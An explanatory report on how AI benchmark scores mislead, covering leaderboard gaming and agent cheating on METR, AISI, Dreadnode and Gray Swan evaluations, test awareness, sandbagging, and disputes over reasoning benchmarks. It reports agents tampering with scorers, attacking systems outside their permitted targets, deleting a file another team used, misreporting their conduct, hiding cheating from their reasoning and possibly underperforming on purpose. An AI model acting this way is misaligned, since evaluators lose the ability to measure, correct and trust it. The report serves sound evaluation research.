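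When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and a model grader, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. The objection is fair, and Zheng and colleagues' constant reply is another reason for caution about scores on that benchmark.

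In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, but the entry was an experimental version, different from the model Meta had released. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that the ranking puzzled users who had tried the released model and thought it worse than some that ranked below it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests so that people could judge the answers themselves, added the released version to the leaderboard and revised its rules.

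The doubtful scores for Reflection 70B came from its developer. Matt Shumer, who ran the startup HyperWrite, announced the model in September 2024 as the best open model in the world and published benchmark scores to support the claim. Outsiders downloaded it, ran the tests and could not reproduce his results. Shumer then gave some testers access to a version on a private server, which did better, but they could not confirm that it was the model he had released.

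## Agents that score without doing the task, 2025 to 2026

Because models now work as agents, developers increasingly test them with programs that check a result, such as whether some code runs or a chess game ended in a win. Polished writing doesn't help a model pass such a test, but an agent that can act on a computer can sometimes interfere with the test.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to win at chess against Stockfish, a program it cannot beat. The model never won a normal game, but in 88% of its runs it tampered with the system running the game.

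### How evaluators score an agent

The evaluator usually puts the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with instructions and some files. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, a scoring program checks the result. In a coding task, it runs tests on the agent's code. In a security task, it may compare the agent's answer with a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a system the agent has to break into. The score depends only on this check, so it is valid only if the agent can't pass without doing the task.

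An agent can sometimes find the answer on the web or in the test's own files. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had an announced score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from a record of the official fixes. If the scorer runs in the same environment as the agent, the agent may be able to change the scorer or its output. A scorer may also accept something easier than the task, such as any answer that contains the expected words.

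*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how vulnerable popular benchmarks are to gaming. The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to study how a benchmark works, look for flaws, and write an entry that scores as high as possible without doing any of the tasks. The entry had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and could use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

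BenchJack's entries got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had audited for faulty tasks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affected every task could be enough for a near-perfect score.

Like the constant reply that beat AlpacaEval, these entries show that it is possible to score without doing the task, but not how often ordinary models do it. A perfect score would also make people suspicious, while a model that used the same flaw on one task in ten would be much harder to notice.

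Repairing the benchmarks was difficult. Another coding agent patched the flaws, which stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ways to score. The share of exposed tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% on these four and to zero on two, though BenchJack may have missed some flaws. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to benchmark design, since a patch can't separate an agent and a scorer that share an environment.

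### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is best known for a measure called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

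METR estimates a model's horizon by timing people on software tasks that take from a few minutes to about a day, then running the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve treats each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. To see why this choice can matter so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths.

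| Human time | Honest passes | Passes by cheating | Failures | Success rate if cheating is a failure | If cheating is discarded | If cheating is a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 32 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The horizon is 8 hours if cheating counts as failure and 32 hours if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. If cheating counts as success, the model still passes 70% of the longest tasks, so the horizon is beyond 32 hours and the evaluator can only estimate it by extending the curve past the data.

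In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The runs produced three very different time horizons.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
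|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The time horizon of leading models has been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, how cheating is counted changes the estimate by as much as a year and a half of progress.

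METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range where its tasks give reliable results. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR's standard method, which counts every detected cheating attempt as a failure, gives 11.3 hours. Any cheating METR missed would make that figure too high, but it could also be too low, because Sol might have been able to do some of the failed tasks honestly.

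METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is reasonable, but cheating could have affected those scores too. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reported that this had not changed its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

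Time horizons are imprecise even for a model that never cheats. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in human task times could plausibly move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time would hardly change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

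METR added much longer tasks to its collection in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Longer tasks reduce the need to extend the curve past the data, but evaluators still have to decide how to count attempts that involved cheating.

### Cheating against the rules

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same behaviour in its security tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers tasks in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a flag. The rules limit which systems the model may attack and how. AISI counted any action outside those limits as cheating, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

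AISI ran each of five models 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of two to three percentage points. The three OpenAI models may therefore cheat equally often, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. All five rates are probably too low, because AISI searched the transcripts with another language model, which may have missed some attempts.

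The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the test software for the answer. In one case AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. In a far more serious case that July, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

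AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not reliably mention their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thought might sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. An evaluator can't rely on such answers even if they are sincere, as Clever Hans's questioners showed when they sincerely but wrongly denied giving him signals.

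The models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work, did not reliably reveal cheating either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases, and that Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. At other times, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

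AISI's staff read transcripts of what the model did for every capability result they publish. To the best of their knowledge, no model has gained from undetected cheating in those results, but they can't rule it out, since a reader may miss the same things as the automatic monitor. Reading transcripts is also slow, and AISI worries that pressure to evaluate new models quickly will leave too little time for it.

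### What remains after removing the cheated passes

AISI counted how often models tried to cheat. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode, a security company, also measured how much cheating raised the scores in *Every Model Cheats* (2026). They gave 22 models 23 security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. The puzzles came from past public competitions, and the models could search the web, where people post solutions.

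Each model tried every puzzle three times: once with no instruction about cheating, once with an instruction not to look up or read the answer, and once with a warning of automatic failure that listed the forbidden actions. A language model checked every transcript for cheating. It tended to miss signs buried in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so a second program scanned for commands and search terms typical of cheating. The language model then rechecked the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained.

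| Instruction | Attempts with cheating | Passed | Passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Not to cheat | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Not to cheat, with a threat of failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

With no instruction, the models cheated in 78 of their 210 passes, and removing those passes cut the pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Every model cheated except an older DeepSeek model, which solved nothing in that condition.

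These rates are far higher than earlier ones for Cybench. A US government centre had found cheating in about 0.3% of logs, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues counted more kinds of behaviour, including failed attempts. They also counted web searches for a solution as cheating, even when nobody had forbidden them. That is debatable, but a model that finds a published solution has not shown that it can break into the system.

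The lower figure of 26.1% is not a good measure of the models' ability either, because it counts every pass with signs of cheating as a failure, even if the model could have solved the puzzle without help. When Kouremetis and colleagues told the models not to cheat, the models solved 36.0% honestly. By that comparison, the original pass rate of 41.5% was 5.5 points too high, not 15.4.

Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. With no instruction, it passed 19 puzzles, 11 of them with signs of cheating. When told not to cheat, it passed 20 and cheated on none. Some other models were less able to solve the puzzles without cheating. Grok 4.20 passed 5 puzzles with no instruction, only 2 of them honestly, and it passed 1 honestly under the threat of failure. Each model tried each puzzle only once per condition, so Kouremetis and colleagues warn that a difference of up to four puzzles may be due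 to chance.

Instructions did not stop all the cheating. Eight models still passed at least once by cheating when threatened with failure. The number of attempts that involved searching the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but the number that involved looking for the answer in the test's own environment rose from 15 to 20.

Instructions can also fail completely. In one case from MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), cheating rose from 80% to 95% of runs after the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from each other. In the experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 33% of agents cheated when they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted and had no earlier submissions to look at. The rate was 94% among agents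 that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Cheating rates therefore depend on the conditions in which a model is tested, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

### Why the rates fell in the newest models

By December 2026 some leading models rarely cheated in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The lowest rate was 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the highest rate, 62.8%, and several of the rates in between.

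| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan uses a broad definition that includes overstepping a boundary to finish a job. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using. The margins are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but they can't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

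Better training is one explanation for the low rates. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while its successor never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The training explanation is plausible because AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Developers may therefore be able to reduce cheating without making a model less capable.

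The other explanation is that cheating has become harder to see. A model might hide it better, or recognise a test and behave well only there. (It could also deliberately do badly on a test it recognised.) *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, calls OpenAI's test contrived and easy to recognise. In at least half of the runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. The post suggests that Astra may have recognised the test even more often without writing this down, but gives only indirect evidence: Astra does better than Sol on a related benchmark while writing far less.

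Evaluators had already struggled to interpret what Sol wrote about being tested. Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, found that Sol mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 had. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol may have been worse at recognising tests or have recognised them without saying so. METR reported that Sol did reason about the test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation.

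METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned in June that it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had at least not trained Sol on the contents of its chain of thought. Such training would have given Sol a reason to hide its intentions there.

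Results from more realistic tasks suggest that the improvement is real but smaller than the fall from 48% to zero. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. Such tasks are probably harder for a model to recognise as a test. But the flags cover other misconduct besides cheating, and include only what OpenAI's monitoring noticed. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. An OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* agreed that a low rate of cheating does not prove a model is aligned with what people want, but maintained that Astra is more aligned than Sol.

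Evaluators can rule out some hidden cheating by planting shortcuts in a task and automatically recording whether the agent uses them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in a benchmark of command-line tasks. The method does not depend on the agent's explanations or on a person or model spotting the cheating in a transcript. But it catches only the use of planted shortcuts, and an agent may avoid shortcuts it identifies as possible traps.

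Similarly, an earlier benchmark described by Kouremetis and colleagues contained coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, so every pass was evidence of cheating. Schillings had begun to doubt Clever Hans for much the same reason, when the horse answered questions that had no answer.

### What skill cheating shows

Cheating can take skill, but often not the skill the test is meant to measure. o3's tampering showed that it could navigate and alter a computer system, but gave no evidence that it could beat a strong chess player.

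In a security test, the skills needed to cheat are closer to the skills being tested. A model that breaks into the scoring system has done some hacking, even if that system wasn't its assigned target. But most of the cheating in Dreadnode's study consisted of web searches for published solutions, which require little knowledge of security. An evaluator therefore has to look at what the model did before deciding what its success shows.

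Across all the models, Kouremetis and colleagues found no consistent relationship between honest success and the tendency to cheat. With no instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to cheat on 12 of Dreadnode's 23 puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 on 15, although Opus was a much stronger model.

The pass rate on those attempts may be more informative. Haiku passed only 1 of the 12 puzzles on which it tried to cheat, while Opus passed 11 of its 15. Stronger models may be better at using what they find. But Opus later solved nearly all the puzzles without cheating, so it may have solved some of the 11 largely on its own, after a search it didn't need.

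A model that cheats on a task may therefore still be able to do it honestly. METR's estimate for Sol is over 270 hours if every task on which it cheated counts as a success, and 11.3 hours if they all count as failures. To find out which of those tasks Sol can do, an evaluator would have to close off the shortcut and run them again. This matters to anyone who wants to use the model for real work, where there is usually no hidden answer to find.

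## Real ability dismissed as imitation, 2019 to 2026

Evaluators who know how easily a system can pass a test without having the ability being tested may make the opposite mistake and treat every failure as proof that the ability is missing. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because infants and animals cannot explain why they failed. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that comparisons of humans with machines should use psychologists' methods.

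Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore tested them without asking them to hold anything, using puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected those objects to fall.

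Firestone describes a similar case in which image-recognition networks confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Critics took this as a sign that the networks did not see the way people do. But the networks had to pick a label from a fixed list, while a person can describe the same image freely, for example as grey bars on a swirling background. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the networks' labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

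Some failures remain after researchers remove the suspected obstacle. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim sign language in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking, but he still did not learn its grammar. Nine image networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than chance at telling whether they were the same. Firestone considered this a real gap in the networks' ability.

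The same reasoning can excuse any failure. Von Osten blamed his horse's wrong answers on stubbornness, and an AI company can always blame the test. To avoid this, an evaluator has to name a specific obstacle, remove it and see whether the score rises.

### School arithmetic with the details changed

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could really solve the word problems in GSM8K. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They made harder versions by adding conditions, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10. For another set, they added a statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

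In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
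| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Their results for new names and numbers only weakly support this. Changing only the names had little effect on average scores, and changing the numbers had more. They wrote that performance dropped for every model, but GPT-4o's score barely changed and o1-mini's rose.

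The researchers were also worried that a model's score varied between the 50 sets of questions, by about 15 points for one small model. According to The Decoder, Mehrdad Farajtabar, a member of the team, asked whether a schoolchild's score would vary by about 10% if only the names changed. The team had not tested any schoolchildren. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for comparing machines with an inflated idea of what people can do.

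Chance alone would make a child's scores vary. A child with an 80% chance of getting each question right would average 80 on a 100-question test, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Over fifty such tests, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The models' variation shows that they got some versions of a question right and others wrong, but not why.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight did significantly worse on the new versions. The new versions contained larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the drop was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight. Phi-2 did as well on the new versions as on the old when it could write Python code to do the arithmetic. For two other models,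 the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

A statistically insignificant drop may still be real, and the original scores were on the high side for 21 of Apple's 25 models. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those were slightly easier, every model would tend to score higher on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their results are not significant under their critics' statistical assumptions. The retest covered only small open models, so it does not settle the matter for larger ones.

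Chance cannot explain the much larger drops, such as GPT-4o's 32 points, after the irrelevant statements were added. The dispute there is over whether the statements really were irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. Two OpenAI models left out the donated items, a reasonable reading of that "if". In another case, o1-preview wrongly took 10% off current prices because the question mentioned that prices had been lower the year before.

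Apple did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 similar ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 all did much worse with the added statements, roughly as Apple had found. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the questions and kept only the 117 whose added statements it judged irrelevant. The three models lost between 0 and 2 points on those questions, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

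Apple tested GPT-4o too, which suggests that its recovery is due to the choice of questions rather than to progress since 2024. However, a language model used as a filter may throw out exactly the statements that confuse language models. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that some bags had held 8 kg "last season", which a careful person would probably ignore. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the questions, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. Current models can evidently ignore a clearly irrelevant statement. Nobody gave people the same questions, so it is unknown whether doubtful statements mislead models more than they mislead people.

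### Puzzles that grew too long

Several of the same Apple researchers turned next to puzzles, partly to avoid contamination. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four puzzles to models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

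The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better than ordinary versions of the same models. On large ones, both kinds solved almost none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at about eight.

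Two other results seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzles did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that carries over to harder problems.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Its clearest objection is that Apple included unsolvable versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with a boat for k people can be solved only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. For six or more pairs, Apple used a boat for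 three, which can take at most five pairs across, and counted every attempt as a failure. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also objected that long answers would not fit. The table uses the comment's estimate of ten tokens per move. The last two columns show the chance that a player lists every move correctly if they get each one right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

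| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect list at 99% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost zero | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost zero | 0.03% |

A full list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit, so models were certain to fail there. A list for eight disks fits easily, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop, and quotes output from another person's test in which a model said it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early can explain unfinished lists, but not wrong moves.

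A small, steady rate of slips could explain much of the collapse. As the table shows, a player that gets 99% of moves right usually succeeds with five disks and almost always fails with eight, even though it reasons the same way. This would also explain why supplying the method did not help, since the model may already have known it. A steady rate does not explain why Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks when it got past move 100 with 10. Even if slips are the cause, they are a real limitation in a system that someone wants to rely on for hundreds of steps.

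Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, to test whether they knew the method without making them type out the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy". Lawsen gives no exact figures and admits that there were too few trials for firm conclusions. A Tower of Hanoi program is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models could have memorised it. The result still matters in practice, because an agent that can write and run such a program can solve the puzzle without listing the moves itself.

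### From the Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty, if they really are unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open ones. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

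Finding them was useful because Bloom had missed them, but it showed skill at searching the literature, not at proving theorems. In 2026 AI did produce new proofs. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

A model could not have memorised the first proof of an open problem, but it could have guessed the answer. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a model that merely declared it true would not have demonstrated any ability. The evidence of ability is the proof, which has to connect accepted facts to the conclusion without a gap.

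A computer can check that connection if someone writes the proof in a formal language. The checking program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what comes before. Confident prose, which misled the human raters in Wen and colleagues' study, has no effect on it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass, but confirming this is far easier than checking the whole proof by hand.

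In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its paper *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. This is different evidence from proving a new theorem, because Andrew Wiles had published his proof in 1995 and the agents could draw on three decades of writing about it. But they had no complete formal version to copy, and the checker would have rejected a proof with any gaps.

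Luck and selection matter less for a proof than for a leaderboard score, because a correct proof is still correct if it follows a thousand failed attempts. Estimating how often the system succeeds still requires a count of the failures, and a single proof does not show that count or how much people contributed. If a mathematician supplied the decisive idea, the proof is evidence of what the person and the machine can do together.

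A new proof does not settle whether the system understands it, since Searle's Chinese room objection applies however good the answers are. The model may have combined known methods in a new way, but mathematicians do this too, and people don't call that reciting an answer.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems but questioned what mathematics gains from such proofs. They argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

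### An argument that general intelligence is impossible

A month after that statement, Landgrebe and Smith argued in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that no machine will ever match the general intelligence of people. They distinguish systems that explicit equations can capture from complex systems, such as people and their surroundings, whose behaviour keeps changing. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of a complex system.

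Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble to show how data can mislead. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, the money grows by 5% a round (the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05). But a player who wins one round and loses the next has only 0.9 of the original sum (1.5 × 0.6), a loss of about 5% a round. The average over players is therefore a poor guide to what happens to one player over time. Landgrebe and Smith call such a process non-ergodic. They argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic too, so a system trained on past examples is not guaranteed to work on future ones.

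Success is still possible without a guarantee. They themselves say that human brains respond well to such situations without preparation. They reply that nobody can model a brain mathematically, but a machine may not need to model a brain to do the same work.

They also argue that high scores are poor evidence of general ability, citing contamination and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. They contrast scores above 70% on that benchmark with about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro when it came out, though they acknowledge that the newer tasks were harder. But by July, three months before they wrote, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had passed 80%. This largely closes the gap, although faults in SWE-Bench Pro make the later score hard to interpret too.

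Landgrebe and Smith say of the audits that an inflated score shows only that the benchmark cannot establish the ability, not that the ability is absent. They add in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

Their bolder prediction is that new tests will show that models cannot cope with text sequences absent from their training data. They cite *The Illusion of Thinking* as evidence that this is already obvious. The first proof of an open problem is such a sequence, so the Riemann proof counts against the prediction as they worded it. It does not refute their wider argument, because mathematics has fixed rules and they expect machines to fail where conditions keep changing. Evidence of general capability would have to include work under changing conditions.

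### Wrong answers in the answer key

Ability can also go unnoticed because the benchmark is wrong. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of hundreds of original problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

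After further human review, the share rose to 42%. Epoch AI released a corrected set in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the review | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems afterwards | 295 | 43 |

If all 147 errors had made the scorer reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. The true limit was probably higher, since an error in a problem doesn't necessarily have this effect. A model could even have gained a point by making the same mistake as the problem's author. Evaluators therefore have to run the models again on the repaired test.

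The review is also evidence of ability, because AI helped find mistakes that expert mathematicians had missed. Separately, OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could make scores too high.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate failure

A sound test can still understate a model's ability if the elicitation is poor. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out that ability. On FrontierMath, a model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens, counting both what it reads and what it writes. With fewer tokens or no tools, the same model might fail problems it could otherwise solve.

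*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* gives several examples of obstacles that evaluators overlooked. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The form of the answer can be an obstacle too. Researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because a model may assign the correct sentence a higher probability without being able to say which one is correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a similar result from a test of whether a model can follow another person's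 false belief. A model that could not answer in the required format still showed the ability in its probabilities.

This kind of help must not give away the answer. Examples that explain the task are fair, but if they resemble the test question too closely, the model can copy the solution. One safeguard, as with Clever Hans, is to use a helper who does not know the answers.

Models may also fail on purpose. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries". A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability if the model had a reason not to try, such as expecting a high score to lead to restrictions. Some deliberate failures can be detected. A model that gets only 10% of a long series of yes-or-no questions right must be using information about the answers, since guessing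 would give about 50%. A more careful model could aim for 50%, and its score would then look the same as that of a model that didn't know the answers.

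## How claims of general capability are checked in 2026

A claim that a model is generally capable covers far more tasks than anyone can test, so people usually infer general capability from good scores on a limited set of benchmarks. This inference is justified only if each benchmark measures the ability it is named after, the benchmarks differ enough that one flaw could not explain all the scores, and the tasks are close enough to real work for success to carry over.

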